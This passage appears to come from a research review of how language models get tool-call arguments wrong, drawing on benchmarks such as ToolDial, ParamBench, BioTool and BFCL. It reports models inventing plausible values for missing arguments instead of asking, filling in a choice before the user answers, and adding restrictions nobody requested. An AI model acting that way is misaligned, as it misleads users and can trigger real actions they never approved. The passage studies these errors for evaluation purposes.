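| Argument names missing from the list | 2,663 | 23 |
| Wrong value | 1,423 | 144 |
| States with any error (of 6,747) | 5,090 | 1,873 |

These categories only loosely match the ones from state tracking. The 1,423 wrong values include both kinds of slot-gate error, ignored slots and spurious values. ToolDial requires the model to list every argument, even the empty ones, so an ignored slot counts as a wrong value rather than a missing argument name. In one example, a user asks how to create a "Basic Plan" for recurring payments, and the model leaves the plan's name empty. In an example of a spurious value, a search returns two payments and the assistant asks the user which one she means, but the model fills in the first payment's identifier without waiting for the answer.

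Deciding whether the API is settled resembles choosing the domain, except that ToolDial's prompt gives a numerical rule for it. A search component scores each API, and the model should treat an API as settled only if it scores at least 0.6. Many of Llama's 1,937 errors on this decision may therefore come from misapplying the rule rather than misunderstanding the user. Fine-tuning almost eliminated these errors and removed most argument errors, but the fine-tuned model often produced no state at all.

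### Valid calls with wrong contents

Newer models rarely break the specification in at least one demanding test. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Getting the Parameters Right*, checked the failed calls of seven frontier models and found that only 2.1% broke the specification. The rest were valid calls with the wrong contents, presumably including unnecessary arguments and missing optional ones as well as wrong values.

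The ParamBench benchmark tests only whether a model fills in a call's arguments correctly, by giving it the right tool and the results of earlier calls. The test set has 293 calls to 24 cloud-networking APIs. In one of them, an engineer asks how a database performed between 03:00 and 09:00 Beijing time. The model has to find the database's identifier in an earlier result, choose the names of three performance measures, and convert the times to UTC, which moves the start to 19:00 the previous day.

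The team also converted calls from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used benchmark by Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*. These are the percentages of calls with every argument exactly right:

| Model | ParamBench, no examples | ParamBench, three examples | BFCL calls, no examples | BFCL calls, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
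| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.4 | 34.5 | 53.5 | 63.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.4 | 41.3 | 5.7 | 61.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 36.5 | 38.9 | 50.6 | 63.5 |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 39.2 | 39.2 | 54.1 | 63.2 |

GPT-5.4's score of 5.7% came from a formatting problem, because software could not parse most of its calls until the prompt included examples. The same examples raised the other three models' scores on the BFCL calls by 9 to 13 points, probably in part by showing them the dataset's conventions. Prompted models also lost points on MultiWOZ for not following that dataset's conventions.

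These scores may overstate how often the calls would have failed in practice, because exact matching would reject, for example, the right three performance measures in a different order. Most individual arguments were right. With three examples, F1 over single arguments was 66% to 81% on ParamBench and 84% to 86% on the BFCL calls. The 24 APIs come from a commercial cloud service whose documentation may have been in the pretraining data, so they were not necessarily new to these models.

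Yu, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, on other APIs from the same service, then used a program that could delete arguments from the model's calls but not change their values. Exact matches rose from 35.8% to 44.4%. Deleting arguments can only correct calls that contain unnecessary ones, so some of this model's errors were equivalent to spurious-value errors.

### Missing, extra and wrong arguments

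Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BioTool*, counted argument errors separately, using 1,408 questions that require a biomedical database. Their examples closely match the errors in dialogue:

- **Missing argument:** the model leaves out the species, and the tool returns data for a different organism.
- **Extra argument:** the model adds a setting that limits the results to the standard versions of a gene's transcripts. The user never asked for this limit.
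- **Wrong value:** the model chooses "blastp" instead of "tblastn", two similarly named programs that search for different kinds of match.

The table shows the percentage of all questions on which a call failed, and the percentage of all questions on which a failed call contained each error. One call can contain several errors.

| Model | Failed calls | Missing | Extra | Wrong value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
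| GPT-5.1 | 35.6 | 5.0 | 34.9 | 28.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.8 | 5.8 | 8.2 | 10.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.6 | 5.8 | 4.0 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3 4B, fine-tuned on BioTool | 2.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

Nearly all of GPT-5.1's failed calls had an extra argument. This may reflect one repeated misunderstanding, because 98% of its calls to one of the three databases succeeded, but only 17% of its calls to another did.

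The table leaves out calls that ran but returned the wrong information. Claude's calls returned exactly the reference result for only 6.5% of questions, but many of the other results may have been acceptable. For example, the reference call for a question about which genetic variants show "strong linkage" uses a threshold of 0.5 that the user never mentioned.

In a separate test that used only APIs absent from its training, the fine-tuned Qwen returned exactly the reference result for 25.7% of questions, while GPT-5.1 did so for 4.2%. Qwen had trained on other functions of the same databases, so it had probably learned some of their conventions.

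Wrong values are the largest group of errors in several other counts. In *Agent Seer* (2026), a system that generates tool calls for test scenarios, wrong values were the main cause of 223 argument failures, and wrong names were the main cause of 11. However, its tools included Git and Redis, which are familiar software. In *From Text to Voice* (2026), wrong values caused 57.2% of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live's failures and 54.3% of GPT-Realtime-1.5's. Those models take spoken requests, so some of their wrong values were misheard words.

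Other models have a different balance of errors. *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* (2026) reports that 64% of the argument errors made by Hammer2.1, a 7-billion-parameter model built for tool calling, were missing arguments and 17% were wrong values. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) reports that wrong values and values of the wrong type were both regular errors for most of the models it tested.

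Leading models can also break specifications when the tools are unfamiliar. In *AgentEscapeBench* (2026), which uses tools outside the models' usual domains, GPT-5 left out a required argument an average of 8.7 times per task at one difficulty level. This does not contradict the 2.1% from ParamBench, because GPT-5 is older than GPT-5.4 and the count includes repeats of the same mistake. But it shows that the low figure may not hold for every model and task.

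None of these papers counts slot confusion separately. *From Text to Voice* comes closest, but it groups values assigned to the wrong argument with missing and invalid arguments. We therefore still don't know how often current models would confuse `leave_at` with `arrive_by`.

### What the leaderboard scores measure

The best-known tool-calling scores provide little information about the arguments models pass to tools. In the current version of BFCL, tasks such as web search and memory make up 40% of the overall score and multi-turn conversations another 30%, according to LLM Reference's *BFCL* page. Other benchmarks score only the outcome. In τ²-bench's telecom test, an assistant and a simulated customer both use tools to solve a technical problem. LLM Stats lists the leading scores on its *Tau2 Telecom* page and covers the benchmark's successor on its *TAU3-Bench* page. *MCP-Atlas* (2026)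 has 1,000 tasks on 36 real MCP servers and checks the facts in the model's final answer. CodingFleet's *MCP Atlas Leaderboard* collects the scores that AI companies have published.

| Benchmark | Highest listed scores | Date |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL, version 4 | 77.5 (best of 56 model variants) | October 2026 |
| τ²-bench, telecom | Claude Opus 4.6 and LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601: 99.3%; GPT-5.4: 98.9% | May 2026 |
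| τ³-bench | MiMo-V2.5-Pro: 72.9% (best of four models) | June 2026 |
| MCP-Atlas | Gemini 3.5 Flash: 83.6%; Claude Fable 5: 83.3% | June 2026 |

A model can make a bad call, correct it and still solve the problem, so a score of 99% on the telecom test doesn't rule out argument errors. The lower scores on τ³-bench could come from planning errors or harder tasks rather than argument errors. Each company measured its MCP-Atlas score with its own test software, so the 0.3-point gap between Gemini and Claude is not meaningful.

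### Correcting a call after an error

A tool can return an error when a model gives it a wrong value, whereas a dialogue state tracker gets no sign of a mistake unless the user objects. In a case from Gao and colleagues, a user asks about a population of goats, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives the species as "goat". The database returns an error because it cannot find an internal name for the species "goat". It expects the scientific name, "capra_hircus". ChatGPT made the same kind of mistake with the "high-end" restaurant.

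The test counted the call as a failure, but an assistant in normal use could read the message and try again. Claude very likely knows the scientific name, so it could correct the species on a second attempt. It also wrote "NextGen" for the population instead of "NextGen:All", the value in the reference call, and correcting that might take a third attempt.

Retrying depends on a useful error message. *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* points out that MCP has no standard way to show whether a call failed because an item does not exist, the user has made too many requests or the login details are wrong. The model may therefore change a correct argument when it only needed to wait. If the model books a taxi to arrive by 18:45 when the user wanted to leave at 18:45, the call produces no error, so nothing prompts a retry.

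Models can fix some mistakes only by asking the user a question. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of tool-use failures, cites a 2024 study in which models tended to invent plausible values for missing arguments instead of asking. Models from 2025 still had this difficulty in *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which included tasks where the assistant should ask for clarification. GPT-5 handled 31.6% of these tasks correctly, Claude Sonnet 4 41.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 46.9%. Models often called a tool when they should have asked.

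### Real effects

A wrong dialogue state is only a record, so the assistant can correct it before acting, but a wrong call may already have sent a taxi. SGD's schemas mark actions such as bookings and payments as transactional so that the assistant can ask for confirmation first. MCP lets developers label a tool as read-only or destructive, and an application can use the label to decide when to ask. If the application shows the visitor the full call when it asks, she can notice that 18:45 is in the wrong field.

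Errors in search calls are harder for the user to notice. If a model adds an internet requirement that the user didn't ask for to a hotel search, the tool may return a normal-looking list that leaves out the best match, with nothing to indicate the mistake to either the model or the user.

### Planning errors and argument errors

In longer tasks, models also have to decide whether to use a tool, which one to use and when to stop. Yu, Liu and colleagues sorted the errors that 2025 models made in 256 conversations with four tasks each:

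| Model | Errors in choosing or planning actions (%) | Wrong type of value (%) | Invented argument (%) | Wrong value (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75.3 | 1.8 | 8.1 | 14.8 |
| GPT-5 | 81.4 | 1.3 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.9 | 1.1 | 6.5 | 10.5 |
| Grok 4 | 78.5 | 2.9 | 6.5 | 12.1 |

The first column includes unnecessary calls, refusals and stopping too early. It also includes a category that combines wrong tool names with missing information, so some of the column's errors may resemble ignored slots.

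The team concludes that planning is now the main obstacle and that models handle arguments comparatively well. On ParamBench, where the right tool is given, frontier models got every argument exactly right in only 29% to 41% of calls, which suggests that arguments are harder than the team's results imply. A model that refuses a task or picks the wrong tool never fills in the right tool's arguments, so it cannot get them wrong. TransferQA's slot-gate errors hid many of its wrong values in the same way.
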